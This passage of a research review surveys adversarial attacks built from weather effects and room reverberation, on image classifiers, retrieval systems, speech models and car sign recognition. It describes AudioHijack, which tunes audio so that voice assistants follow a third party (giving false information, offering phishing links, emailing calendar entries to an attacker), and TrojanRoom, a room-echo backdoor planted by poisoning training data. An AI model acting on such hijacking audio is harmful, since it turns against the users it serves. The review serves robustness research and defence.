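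x₁ = (1 − w) · x + w · R

This has the same form as the haze equation, with 1 − w as the transmission and the rain picture in place of A. The search adjusts only w, up to a maximum of 0.7. It tries to reduce the model's margin for the correct label, which is the photograph's similarity to that label minus its similarity to the closest wrong one. A penalty discourages rain that changes the photograph's appearance too much.

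The first stage rarely fools the model by itself. Across the settings tested against Meta-CLIP, it succeeded at most 12.7% of the time. It is meant to bring the photograph close to being mislabeled, so that the next stage has less to do.

In the second stage, CMA-ES tunes the raindrops together with a few imaginary lamps. The lamps follow the same formula as those in the 2025 relighting attack, but Hu and colleagues simply multiply the brightness of each pixel by a factor G:

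G = 0.5 · L + 0.5

L is the lamplight at that point. The brightness stays the same where L = 1 and falls by half where no lamplight reaches. Further penalties keep the average brightness near a chosen level and limit very bright spots.

Hu and colleagues tested rain on the same 300 photographs from the COCO collection as the relighting study. Rain reduced OpenCLIP's accuracy from 97% to 35%, compared with 46% under tuned relighting, 84% under a tuned shadow and 94% under a tuned patch of natural light. Accuracy in rain was also lower than under relighting for Meta-CLIP (42%) and EVA-CLIP (58%), but slightly higher for OpenAI's CLIP (54%). The coloured triangle that another team tested in April reduced all four models' accuracy more than rain did.

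The researchers also removed parts of the attack to see which mattered. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Version of the attack | OpenCLIP | Meta-CLIP | EVA-CLIP | OpenAI CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and lighting | 62 | 56 | 40 | 39 |
| Without the lighting | 36 | 45 | 31 | 27 |
| Without raindrops of several sizes | 12 | 17 | 13 | 20 |
| Relighting attack, for comparison | 51 | 34 | 14 | 42 |

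The raindrops account for most of the attack's effect. In Hu and colleagues' results, removing the lighting weakened the attack by 26 points against OpenCLIP, the smallest model, and by only 9 against EVA-CLIP, the largest, although they write that the lighting matters mainly for larger models.

Without its varied raindrops, the attack was also much weaker than the relighting attack against three of the four models, although both use the same kind of lamps. This fits the suspicion that CLIP is confused by IC-Light's redrawing of the photograph as well as by the light.

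The study's main weakness is that its table has no row for rain at random settings. Random relighting caused about half as much loss in OpenCLIP as tuned relighting did, and random rain of the same density might have a similar effect. Without that figure, we can't tell how much of the 62-point loss came from the search and how much from heavy rain.

Hu and colleagues then showed the rainy photographs to larger models without tuning the photographs again. LLaVA-1.6 answered 37% of questions correctly, down from 64%, and OpenFlamingo 14%, down from 45%. Caption scores fell too, from 72.1% to 46.6% for LLaVA-1.6. The drop in caption scores is harder to interpret than the drop in correct answers, because GPT-4o graded each caption partly on how confident it sounded and took off points for words such as "maybe" and "might". A model that became more cautious in heavy rain would lose points, although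 caution is sensible when a picture is hard to see. The grading of answers to questions had no such rule.

All the rain in this study was software, and the researchers report no test with real water or a camera.

### Fog over satellite pictures

Fog and clouds are common in satellite and aerial pictures, which makes them a natural disguise for attacks. In *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026) introduce FogFool, an attack on classifiers that label such pictures as, for example, a river, a golf course or a car park. They criticize earlier weather attacks on these pictures for using artificial shapes, such as circles and triangles, or clouds with visible noise.

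Their fog starts from Perlin noise, a method that computer-graphics artists use to draw clouds and smoke. The program lays a grid over the picture and gives each grid corner an arrow pointing in a random direction. At any point inside a cell, each of the four surrounding corners contributes a value that depends on how well its arrow lines up with the direction from the corner to the point. A smooth blend of the four values gives a soft, irregular pattern. Real fog has both broad banks and fine wisps, so the program adds six such patterns:

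fog(u, v) = Σₖ 2⁻ᵏ · noise(2ᵏu, 2ᵏv), for k = 0 to 5

Here u and v are the position in the picture. Each layer has details half the size of the previous layer's and is half as strong, so the coarsest layer supplies about half of the total.

The attack then makes a fog layer F from this pattern and mixes it with the picture x:

x′ = 0.6 · F + 0.4 · x

The haze equation uses a single brightness A for the haze and lets the transmission vary from place to place. FogFool gets this backwards by fixing the transmission at 0.4 everywhere and varying the fog's brightness from 0.2 to 1. Under the darkest fog, a bright pixel of 0.8 becomes 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44. White fog cannot darken a pixel like that, so parts of the pattern behave more like a cloud's shadow. A viewer may not notice, but the formula does not fully justify the word "physically" in the paper's title.

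FogFool uses gradients to adjust the fog separately at each pixel and in each colour, rather than tuning only a few numbers such as the fog's thickness and drift. It blurs the fog slightly after every step. At the published settings, this tuning can change a pixel's value in the final picture by at most about 10 on a scale of 255. FogFool is therefore close to a norm-bounded perturbation hidden under a thick layer of random fog.

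Without tuning, fog as dense as FogFool's did limited harm, and most of the eight classifiers kept over 90% of their usual accuracy. With tuning, the attack succeeded 96.8% of the time on a collection with 21 types of scene (UCM) and 99.96% on a larger one with 44 (NWPU). These rates exclude pictures that the classifier already misclassified. FogFool could also make the classifier choose a particular wrong label, with success rates of 97.7% and 99.9%. Shadows had mostly failed at this, and FogFool probably did better because it can adjust every pixel.

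Those tests gave the attacker full access to the classifier. For a black-box test, Zhuang and colleagues tuned the fog against three classifiers and tried the resulting images on five others. On average, the fog fooled these five 51.6% of the time on UCM and 83.7% on NWPU, compared with 50.6% and 76.3% for the best of seven ordinary noise attacks. The narrow lead on UCM came almost entirely from AlexNet, an old network. The fog fooled it 44% of the time, and the noise attacks at most 19%. Against three of the other four classifiers, at least one noise attack did better than the fog. The comparison also favours the fog because its success rate includes errors that thick fog causes without any tuning.

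One classifier tended to mistake foggy pictures for golf courses and another for rivers, while all the classifiers tended to mistake chaparral, a kind of dense scrub, for forest. The researchers also mapped which parts of a picture influenced one classifier most. In a clear picture of an airfield, it was mainly the aeroplane. The tuned fog shifted the influence to the ground around the aeroplane, although a person could still see the aeroplane.

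Zhuang and colleagues report no physical test. One seems impractical, because someone would have to shape a fog bank so precisely that every pixel, seen from orbit, was within a few brightness levels of its target.

### Clouds that mislead a search

Some systems look up information before they answer, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Given an aerial picture and a question, the system searches a library for the texts that best match the picture, then passes the picture and the texts to a vision-language model, which writes the answer. In *From Clouds to Hallucinations*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked the search step with CloudWeb, which adds clouds to the picture so that the system finds texts about weather instead of texts about the place.

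CloudWeb really does work with a short list of settings. They are the severity of the weather, the opacity of the clouds, the strength of the background haze, the softness of the cloud edges, and a random seed that determines the clouds' shape. The program first adds the haze and then the clouds:

H = (1 − β) · x + β · C
x′ = (1 − a) · H + a · C

The first line is the haze equation with a transmission of 1 − β at every pixel. C is the colour of the cloud, and a is its opacity at that pixel. With β = 0.1, a = 0.7 and C = 0.9, pixel values of 0.2 and 0.8 become about 0.71 and 0.87. The contrast between them falls from 0.6 to 0.16, so the ground almost disappears beneath the cloud. The haze outside the cloud is barely noticeable.

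The search engine in these systems is a version of CLIP, which turns each picture and each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. The attacker needs a copy of it to tune the clouds. The tuning rewards clouds that make the picture more similar to texts about weather and less similar to texts about the scene, and it penalises clouds that cover too much. New cloud settings come from differential evolution, which adds the difference between two existing settings to a third. At the published settings, the tuning takes about 90 tries and 43 seconds per picture on one graphics card.

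Han and colleagues tested 700 pictures from seven collections. The table shows the percentage of pictures with at least one weather text among the top five results.

| Search model | Clean picture | Random noise cloud | Fixed CloudWeb clouds | Tuned CloudWeb clouds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoRSCLIP | 0.7 | 5.6 | 16.4 | 43.3 |
| RemoteCLIP | 0.9 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 8.6 |
| OpenAI CLIP, smaller | 0.9 | 4.3 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
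| OpenAI CLIP, larger | 0.9 | 15.3 | 22.1 | 39.3 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.4 | 3.6 | 11.3 | 19.9 |

The fixed-cloud column provides a baseline, which the rain study lacks. Compared with fixed clouds, tuned clouds raised the rate by 27 percentage points for GeoRSCLIP but by only 2 for RemoteCLIP. Making the search return a weather text is also much harder than changing its results. Blurring the image alone changed the top five results in over 99% of cases for every model, but hardly ever brought up a weather text.

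Clouds tuned against GeoRSCLIP also worked on the other models. They produced weather texts for 18.1% of pictures with RemoteCLIP, 23.3% with the smaller OpenAI model and 26.9% with OpenCLIP. All three rates are higher than those for clouds tuned against these models directly. The attack was weaker after transfer only on the larger OpenAI model, although Han and colleagues describe the transfer as losing some attack strength. More harmful clouds evidently existed for the other three models, and the direct search either missed them or rejected them because of its penalties. The figures in the last column are therefore low estimates of what CloudWeb can do.

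The attack's success also depends on what the library contains. In the same test, the success rate against GeoRSCLIP was 19% with a sample of 10,000 texts and 41% with the full library. Cloud was a far easier target than fog or smoke, which is consistent with the perturbation's cloud-like appearance. The attack failed on some scenes. A baseball field under tuned clouds still brought up texts about baseball fields, and a lake brought up texts about sunlight reflecting off water.

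To test whether the wrong texts affected the answers, the researchers gave six vision-language models these texts along with the 303 pictures for which the attack on GeoRSCLIP had succeeded. The strongest reported effect was on Qwen2.5-VL, which newly mentioned weather in 172 answers (57%). That is about a quarter of the original 700 pictures, assuming no change in the rest. LLaVA-1.5 newly mentioned weather in 86 answers.

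A new mention of weather is not always a mistake, though, because the altered picture does contain a cloud. The model may also have noticed the cloud in the picture rather than in the texts, and the count doesn't separate the two. Answers that miss what the scene contains are clearer failures. When asked how many buildings a picture showed, LLaVA-1.5 answered that there were many before the attack and none after it. In another example, the attack helped. Asked whether a picture of an airfield was more likely to show a meadow or an aeroplane, LLaVA-1.5 wrongly chose the meadow for the clean picture and correctly chose the aeroplane for the cloudy one.

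Han and colleagues showed one tuned picture to 30 people, and 21 judged its clouds artificial. Of 37 vision-language models that gave a valid answer, 19 also labelled them artificial. One picture is too few to judge the method by, but making the clouds subtler would make the attack less effective. In one test, the full attack had a success rate of about 41%, which fell to 8% when the clouds' opacity was lowered. Han and colleagues altered only image files and report no physical test.

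### What is a weather attack when nobody controls the weather?

An attacker might interfere with the camera instead of the weather. The most practical way is to put water on a lens or a window, and the raindrop experiment suggests that even careless splashing can cause errors. But someone who can reach the camera could also cover it or turn it away, so drops make sense only if the attacker wants the system to keep running and the fault to look accidental. Designed drops would give more control over the error, if anyone could place them accurately and stop them from sliding.

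An attacker who knows that a system fails in thick fog can also wait for a foggy day, which requires no equipment. Because this attacker has to take whatever weather arrives, the relevant evidence comes from tests with untuned weather, and those results vary widely. Ordinary synthetic rain fooled Inception v3 in 39% to 46% of cases, while untuned fog reduced the accuracy of most satellite classifiers by less than a tenth. None of these studies tested an attacker who waits, and a pattern as specific as FogFool's would never occur by chance.

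All three 2026 attacks edit the image, so they only work on systems that accept images from outsiders. An attacker with that access could also add ordinary adversarial noise, which was slightly more effective than FogFool when the attacker knew the classifier (99.8% against 96.8% on UCM). Fog's advantages are that it works better against unknown classifiers, survives image compression better and gives viewers an innocent explanation. The last advantage depends on the fog or cloud looking real, and CloudWeb's human judges were mostly unconvinced.

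These searches can also serve as stress tests when there is no attacker. Hu and colleagues present their attack as a way to probe robustness, and Han and colleagues intend CloudWeb for the same use. A stress test has to use weather that can occur, which FogFool's pixel-by-pixel tuning does not ensure. It also has to report how the system performs in random weather of the same strength. A classifier that fails in 98.6% of cases with rain chosen by the search and 45.5% with ordinary rain already has a serious problem without an attacker.

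## How can reverberation carry an attack on a speech or audio model?

Reverberation is easier to imitate than rain or fog because a single list of numbers, the room impulse response, describes how a room changes any sound travelling from one fixed point to another. An attacker can alter that list and apply it to a recording to change a speech system's output while keeping the words clear to a listener.

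### What a room does to a sound

Digital audio is a sequence of numbers, often 16,000 per second, that trace the air pressure from moment to moment. Suppose a very short sound is [1, 0.5, 0] and the room's impulse response is [1, 0, 0.3]. The 1 represents the sound that travels straight to the microphone, and the 0.3 represents a reflection that arrives two steps later with 30% of the strength. Convolution adds the two copies:

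direct sound: [1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0]

reflection: [0, 0, 0.3, 0.15, 0]

result: [1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0]

For any sound x and impulse response r, the value at step n is:

(x ∗ r)(n) = Σₘ x(m) · r(n − m)

Real impulse responses contain thousands of numbers. Sound travels about 343 metres per second, so a reflection that travels 3.43 metres farther than the direct sound arrives 10 milliseconds, or 160 steps, after it. A few strong reflections come first, followed by a dense tail that fades away. Engineers summarise the fading by the reverberation time, the time the sound takes to drop by 60 decibels, to a millionth of its energy.

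The difference between echo and added noise is easiest to see if we describe a sound by its strength at each frequency f. Convolution then becomes multiplication, while noise is still an addition:

echo: X′(f) = X(f) · R(f)

noise: X′(f) = X(f) + D(f)

Convolution reshapes the energy already in a recording, while noise also adds energy where there was none. Suppose some speech has a strength of 2 at one frequency and 0 at another. A room that multiplies both by 1.1 changes the first to 2.2 and leaves the second at 0. Noise with a strength of 0.2 can change the first by just as much, but it also raises the second to 0.2, where there is no speech to cover it, and listeners hear this as hiss or electronic noise. An echo can spill into the pause after a word, but only as a fading copy of that word.

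### When rooms were only an obstacle

Attackers first used impulse responses to keep an adversarial perturbation effective when the audio was played aloud. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* targeted DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser, and hid phrases such as "open the door" in four-second clips of music. The attack convolved the altered music with impulse responses from a collection of 615, added random background noise, and adjusted the perturbation until DeepSpeech still returned the phrase.

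For the phrase "hello world", the researchers could also make the attack work without using impulse responses to simulate rooms, but the perturbation then needed 22 times as much power in a piece by Bach and 36 times as much in a pop song.

The study reports 100% success for all six combinations of clip and phrase, both from a loudspeaker half a metre away and over FM radio. For each combination, the researchers played 500 intermediate versions ten times each, which took more than 18 hours, then reported the version with the least noise that had worked every time. The 100% therefore shows that such a version existed for the meeting room they used, but it is weak evidence of how often a new attempt would succeed elsewhere. Among 25 listeners per clip, 32% to 56% noticed something abnormal, though none could make out the hidden phrase.

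In *IMPERIO*, Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) objected that this method requires access to the room. They instead tuned their noise against simulated box-shaped rooms with random dimensions, positions and reverberation times. They attacked Kaldi, a recogniser with a different design. In a laboratory with adjustable acoustics, at most five of 20 altered recordings produced exactly the intended sentence at a reverberation time of 0.42 seconds, and at most two did at 0.65 seconds. One recording worked in an office even with the loudspeaker outside the open door.

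Schönherr and colleagues also tried tuning the noise to the laboratory's own echo. On average, Kaldi got more of the intended words right with the general version, but each version produced six completely successful recordings across speech, music and birdsong. The researchers concluded from the averages that an attacker gains nothing by knowing the room. Their results support the weaker conclusion that knowing the room isn't necessary.

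In both studies, reverberation was a distortion the attack had to withstand, and the perturbation was still noise. When Schönherr and colleagues tried to hide this noise below the threshold of hearing, at most two of 20 recordings worked.

### AdvReverb

Meng Chen and Li Lu of Zhejiang University have worked with different colleagues on three studies that use reverberation itself as the attack. The first, AdvReverb, uses an altered impulse response instead of added noise.

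According to Chen and colleagues, one altered impulse response for a whole recording gives too little control to produce a chosen word or voice. The program therefore uses a transcript to find where each speech sound begins and ends, and gives each piece a filter of its own. It joins very short sounds into longer pieces, and overlaps neighbouring pieces slightly so that the joins don't click. All the filters start as copies of one real impulse response, r. The program then adjusts them to solve this problem:

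minimise L(F(x′), y) + α · [ (1/K) · Σₖ ‖r − r′ₖ‖ + ‖x ∗ r − x′‖ ]

L measures how far the system's output F(x′) is from the attacker's target y. The first term in the square brackets, averaged over the K pieces, penalizes filters r′ₖ that move away from the real impulse response. The second penalizes a finished recording x′ that differs from the same speech with an ordinary echo. The number α sets the weight of both penalties.

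The tuned filters differed from the real impulse response mostly in the weak tail, and hardly at all in the strong early reflections. Chen and colleagues attribute most of the attack's success to the tail.

The method is less natural than its name suggests, because a room's impulse response doesn't change from one speech sound to the next as long as the speaker, the microphone and everything else in the room stay still. The attacker also has many values to adjust. A three-second music clip split into 15 pieces, each with its own 0.2-second filter, gives the attacker 48,000 adjustable numbers at the usual 16,000 samples per second, as many as an attacker who adds noise could change. As with the fog that researchers tuned pixel by pixel, penalties rather than a lack of choices keep the result ordinary.

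All the attacks were targeted, so an attempt succeeded only if the system returned a particular keyword, speaker or sentence. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, for the white-box attacks, how closely the result matched an ordinary echo.

| Task | White-box success | Signal-to-noise ratio against ordinary echo | Black-box success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting a keyword | 0.99 | 30.3 dB | 0.93 |
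| Identifying a speaker | 0.97 | 29.1 dB | 1.00 |
| Transcribing speech | 0.95 | 18.7 dB | 0.73 |

The white-box success rates are all similar because Chen and colleagues relaxed the penalties for each task until success reached about 95%, so the third column is more informative. Transcription needed a much larger departure from the ordinary echo than the other two tasks, presumably because the attacker has to control a whole sentence.

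The black-box attacks used music instead of speech and estimated gradients from the system's outputs. They needed between 2,300 and 63,103 queries per recording, and the sound quality was worse. Limiting or charging for queries would make such an attack slow or expensive.

Attacks that started from impulse responses with weaker reverberation succeeded somewhat more often but sounded worse, and longer filters had the same effect. Chen and colleagues measured success on audio files and don't report recording the attacks through a microphone. If an attack were played through a loudspeaker, the room would add a second echo to the designed one, and the studies of 2018 and 2020 show how much that can weaken an attack.

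### What the listeners compared

In AdvReverb's listening test, 30 volunteers heard clips both from a loudspeaker half a metre away and through earphones. Two of the attacks also had a version designed to survive Dompteur, a filter that removes sound people cannot hear.

| Attack | Clips used for comparison | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise with a limit on its peak | Original recordings | 0.07 |
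| Noise with a penalty on its energy | Original recordings | 0.06 |
| Noise below the threshold of hearing | Original recordings | 0.28 |
| The same noise, adapted to Dompteur | Original recordings | 0.07 |
| Tuned reverberation | Recordings with an ordinary echo | 0.37 |
| Tuned reverberation, adapted to Dompteur | Recordings with an ordinary echo | 0.22 |

The paper's introduction gives 0.33 for AdvReverb, which matches neither of the two results nor their average, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. All three figures are well above those for ordinary noise. The adapted version's 0.22 is the fairest figure to quote for an attack that has to get past a filter. People detected that version much more easily than you would expect from the headline figure.

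The middle column matters more than this discrepancy because the volunteers' tasks differed. In the noise-attack tests, they had to tell altered recordings from untouched ones. In the AdvReverb test, both kinds of clip had an echo, and they had to tell one echo from another. Because that is harder, part of the gap between 0.06 and 0.37 comes from the design of the test.

The objective measurements depend on the same choice. Suppose an attacker strengthens the reflection of the earlier short sound [1, 0.5, 0] from 0.3 to 0.33, which produces [1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.165, 0]. The signal-to-noise ratio is 9.6 decibels relative to the dry sound, because the whole reflection counts as noise, but 30.8 decibels relative to the sound with its natural reflection, because only the extra tenth of the reflection counts.

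Chen and colleagues argue that comparing AdvReverb with dry speech, where it scored below −4 decibels, is an unfair test of convolution because an ordinary echo scores about as badly. On a standard measure of speech quality, which runs from 1.02 to 4.56, AdvReverb also scored poorly against dry speech (below 1.90) but better against speech with an ordinary echo (3.11 to 3.82).

The argument depends on what the listener knows. Someone who overhears a voice across a living room expects an echo and has no dry version to compare it with, so an echoing reference is reasonable. An inspector who can look up the original file would notice the change at once, and a person who hears a familiar song might too. An attack that closely resembles an ordinary echo can therefore pass for reverberation and still be distinguishable from the original recording.

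Noise attacks have also become harder to notice. *Hearing Without Noticing?* (2026) describes an attack that uses music suited to the hidden command and shapes the perturbation around what people pay attention to. In a study with 200 participants, 55.6% took the physical attacks for harmless audio, over 20% better than with earlier methods. This figure counts only missed attacks, so it isn't directly comparable with an equal error rate, which also depends on false alarms. Still, AdvReverb's advantage over the noise attacks available in 2023 may not hold against newer ones.

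### AudioHijack and the voice assistants

AudioHijack, an attack that Chen and colleagues published in April 2026, uses altered recordings to make audio-language models follow a third party's instructions instead of the user's. Such a model can write a misleading answer and, if it has access to tools, search the web or send an email, whereas a keyword spotter can only return the wrong word.

The attacker might tamper with a podcast, a piece of music or a participant's audio in an online meeting. AudioHijack adjusts the recording so that a language model's answer begins with words the attacker chose, such as an agreement to carry out a web search. The model writes its answer in small units of text, called tokens, and each token depends on the ones before it, so the model continues as if the user had asked for the search. The attack doesn't rely on a spoken command, because people would hear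 it and some models don't follow spoken instructions.

The attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, so the program tunes each recording over many sample requests. It also rewards changes that draw the model's attention to the recording and away from the request. Attention here means the numerical weights that determine how much each part of the input affects the next token. Against one model, recordings tuned for a single request without this reward worked for 18% to 65% of other requests, depending on the goal. Tuning over many requests raised success above 77% for every goal.

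The method of disguise closely follows AdvReverb. The program splits the recording into short frames, filters each frame with its own altered impulse response, and penalises any departure from an ordinary echo. It then restores the original loudness.

Chen and colleagues tested 13 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on requests they hadn't used for tuning. The goals included making the model claim that it couldn't hear the audio, give false information, offer phishing links or misuse tools. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96% depending on the goal. The lowest was for a two-step task in which the assistant had to read the user's calendar and email the entries to the attacker. One model, Voxtral-Mini, often asked the user for confirmation before sending the email, which reduced the success rate on that model to 59%.

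The attack was much less successful on SpeechGPT, which showed the intended behaviour in only 15% to 42% of cases. On every other model, the attack's average success rate was at least 90% for the goals that didn't involve tools. SpeechGPT converts sound into a vocabulary of 1,000 audio tokens, compared with more than 16,300 in two similar models, and Chen and colleagues suggest that this leaves the attacker too few ways to steer it.

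The attack works less often on longer recordings. When the researchers altered 15 seconds of a one-minute clip, the smallest model responded 97% of the time that it couldn't hear the audio. With 15 altered seconds in a ten-minute clip, the rate fell to 58%, and altering 30 seconds raised it to 89%. Preparing one recording took between half an hour and almost two hours on two graphics cards.

To test commercial voice agents, the team tuned recordings on open models and sent them to agents from Microsoft and Mistral. Two of the three agents were closely related to the open models. The third, Voxtral-Small, has the same audio component as the model used for tuning but a different, larger language model. The table shows how often each agent misbehaved in the way the team intended.

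| Attacker's goal | Microsoft Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral Voxtral-Mini | Mistral Voxtral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that it can't hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuse the user's request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Give false information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Offer a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopt another persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuse a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

All the recordings in this test had already worked on an open model, so the rates for a new recording would be somewhat lower. The drop for Voxtral-Small is more important. A simple refusal transfers fairly well to a different language model, but an exact web address is hard to transfer. Chen and colleagues say that transfer between model families remains weak. They reported the problem to both companies and didn't test other companies' flagship voice assistants.

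The paper's title calls the attack imperceptible, but the evidence for this is thin, and the team ran no listening test. They compared the altered recordings with copies that have an ordinary echo and measured signal-to-noise ratios of 28.6 to 30.1 decibels. For the best of the noise attacks they ran for comparison, the ratios were 22.2 to 27.2 decibels, measured against the originals without an echo. So the gap again depends partly on the reference recording. Using echoed copies as the reference is easier to defend here than for a familiar song, because a user who uploads a tampered meeting recording has probably never heard a clean version.

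In one scenario the researchers describe, an agent automatically collects audio from web pages or messages. If nobody listens to the recording, the attacker doesn't need a disguise. Reverberation helps hide AudioHijack from people, but the attacker hijacks the model by tuning the recording against it.

### A real room as the trigger

AdvReverb and AudioHijack simulate a room's reverberation in software. TrojanRoom, the attack in *Devil in the Room* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024), uses the echo of an actual room. It is a backdoor, which means the attacker tampers with the training data so that a model later gives a chosen answer whenever it receives a particular trigger. Here the trigger is the way a room sounds, and the attacker activates the backdoor by speaking in that room. Nobody alters the speech during the attack, so TrojanRoom isn't an adversarial example in the strict sense.

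The attacker first has to estimate the room's echo without setting up measuring equipment there. A visit gives the room's dimensions, its wall materials and the position of the microphone. A textbook formula by the acoustician Carl Eyring turns the first two into an estimate of the reverberation time T:

T = 24 · ln(10) · V / (−c · S · ln(1 − a))

V is the room's volume, S is the total area of its surfaces, c is the speed of sound, and a is the average share of sound that the surfaces absorb. One room in the study measured 6.0 by 5.5 by 2.6 metres, giving a volume of 85.8 cubic metres and a surface area of 125.8 square metres. If the surfaces absorbed 20% of the sound, the reverberation time would be about 0.49 seconds. Carpets and curtains that doubled the absorption would cut it to about 0.22 seconds.

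A neural network trained on measured and simulated rooms then generates many impulse responses that fit this description. The attacker convolves some training recordings with these impulse responses and labels the results with the target answer. Engineers routinely add echo to training data to prepare a model for real rooms, so recordings with an echo don't stand out. The attacker poisons only one kind of recording, such as a particular voice or an unused command word, so other people in the same room can use the system normally.

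Chen and colleagues tested the backdoor on three command recognisers and three speaker recognisers in five rooms, playing recorded speech through a loudspeaker to stand in for the attacker. It worked in 93% to 99% of attempts on the command recognisers and 97% to 100% on the speaker recognisers, while accuracy on ordinary speech fell by less than three percentage points. The attack performed poorly when the team chose echoes at random instead of fitting them to the room, which suggests that the models had learned something specific about the room.

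Results varied more with live speech. Five volunteers each spoke 200 commands and 50 longer sentences, and average success rates ranged from 43% to 95% for commands and from 86% to 100% for speaker recognition. Because these were real voices, there is no obvious sign of a loudspeaker for a check to detect.

The researchers also asked 30 listeners to pick out the poisoned clips. They identified 22% of the clips with the room's echo, compared with 50% to 87% of clips with other triggers, such as tones or background noise. It is unclear whether 22% is better than guessing without the share of clean clips that listeners wrongly picked.

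TrojanRoom requires access to the training data, and in the team's tests the attacker had to poison at least 5–6% of it for good results. The backdoor is also specific to one room. In a second room with similar dimensions and materials, the success rate fell to 37–69% for command recognition and 42–92% for speaker recognition, and in dissimilar rooms it was usually far lower. Adding or removing chairs made little difference, but rearranging the desks and chairs weakened the attack considerably, so someone moving furniture may disable the backdoor by accident.

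### Reverberation as protection

The same principle can protect speakers from voice cloning. Voice-cloning programs need only a few seconds of speech to imitate a person. They turn the sample into a list of numbers that describes the voice, then generate new speech from that list. *ClearMask* turns a recording into an adversarial example before its owner publishes it, so that the cloning program extracts the wrong description and the clone sounds like somebody else.

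ClearMask removes a few frequencies, changes the texture of the sound, and then adds a short echo. It creates the echo by tuning a real impulse response to push the voice description towards that of a very different speaker. The impulse response lasts at most 30 milliseconds because people hear reflections within that time as part of the original sound. A reflection can travel only about ten metres further than the direct sound in that time, so the limit excludes most of the echo of a large hall.

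The researchers tuned the changes on three open cloning programs and tested them on three others. They counted a success when the speaker recogniser ECAPA-TDNN, which AdvReverb had also attacked, refused to accept the clone as the real person. It rejected only 4% to 11% of clones made from unprotected speech. With the tuned echo alone, it rejected 84% to 95%, and with all three steps at least 99.8%. With just the first two steps, it rejected 94% to 100%, so adding the echo to them made only a small difference.

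The protection also worked against two commercial cloning services. The recogniser rejected 99% of the clones from ElevenLabs and 98% of those from Play.ht. When 28 people compared clones with the real voices, they judged less than 2% of the clones from protected speech to be similar, and none to sound like the same speaker.

Speech protected by ClearMask still differs from the original. A program that rates quality and naturalness on a five-point scale gave it 3.12, just above the level the researchers consider clear. AntiFake, an earlier method based on added noise, scored 2.82. The gap was wider among human listeners, who gave ClearMask 4.26 out of 5 and AntiFake 2.41.

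LiveMask, a version for live calls, can't tune an echo to each sentence, so it prepares one filter per person in advance from 150 seconds of speech. It applies that filter to everything the person says, with a delay of about 30 milliseconds. Combined with the removal of a fixed set of frequencies, the filter misled cloning programs enough that ECAPA-TDNN rejected 99% of the clones from ElevenLabs and 97% of those from Play.ht.

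## Do these attacks work against vehicles, and not only image classifiers?

A vehicle's software finds objects in each camera frame, tracks them across frames, combines the result with data from other sensors, predicts how other road users will move, plans a path, and turns the plan into steering and braking. A misread frame leads to a wrong manoeuvre only if the error persists through all of these steps.

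### From a misread frame to a wrong manoeuvre

*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences for cars, ground robots and drones, and traces how far each kind of error propagates. SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a label security researchers use for reviews that organise a whole field.

The tracking stage, which links detections of the same object over time, removes many errors. A tracker tolerates short gaps, so if the detector misses a pedestrian in one frame and finds the same person in the next, the miss may not affect the planner. An attacker who wants to hide the pedestrian has to fool the detector in many consecutive frames.

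Tracking can also make an error last longer. Using recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues changed the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker started a new track for the supposed motorcycle and discarded the old one along with its history. The new track was too short for the prediction software to forecast where the car would go. The researchers inserted the wrong label directly, so the experiment doesn't show how easily an attacker could cause a misclassification that lasts that long.

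Prediction software also has safeguards. Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, smooths the paths of objects before forecasting their movement, and it may make no forecast for objects that barely move. One published attack used small detection errors to make a parked car seem about to pull out, but Zhang and colleagues point out that Apollo would not have made a forecast for that car.

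At the planning stage, the effect of an error can depend on the traffic. A false obstacle close ahead forces the vehicle to brake whatever else is happening. A vehicle that misses a stop sign breaks a traffic rule but causes a collision only if somebody is crossing. The review doesn't cover vehicles that use a single neural network to turn sensor data into driving commands, and these may lack the separate stages where an error could disappear.

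### A sign that stays in memory

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four commercially sold car models from 2023 and 2024, all from popular brands. On the roof of a parking structure, they drove the cars past stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs altered with printed stickers designed to prevent detection. They rebuilt three attacks from earlier papers and tuned each one on two publicly available detectors, without access to the cars' software.

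Of the four cars tested, one recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both. This gave five pairs of car and sign, and 30 combinations of pair, attack and detector. The researchers tried each combination three times and counted a success if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Two combinations, both involving stop signs and the same car, succeeded every time. The other 28 failed every time, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against detectors that the attacker had not studied. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, had also fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original paper, but it failed on all four cars in this test.

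To find out why, the researchers showed a stationary car a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present in every trial. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization. The system stores a sign's type and position until the car has passed it, however long that takes. An ordinary object tracker typically drops a hidden object within three seconds.

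With such a memory, a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could store the sign. If there are 10 such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of success at each, its overall chance is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The same memory helps a fake sign, because the car needs to detect it only once. With a 10% chance at each moment, the fake sign's overall chance of success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

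Wang and colleagues turned this into a formula for hiding attacks:

S = f₁ᵏ · f₂ᵏ · … · fₙᵏ, with k = d / (n · v · t)

S is the estimated success rate against the whole system. The researchers divide the approach to the sign into n stretches of road, and fᵢ is the share of frames in stretch i in which the attack works. The car drives at speed v and can normally detect the sign from distance d. Storing a sign takes time t, so the car has d / (v · t) chances to store it.

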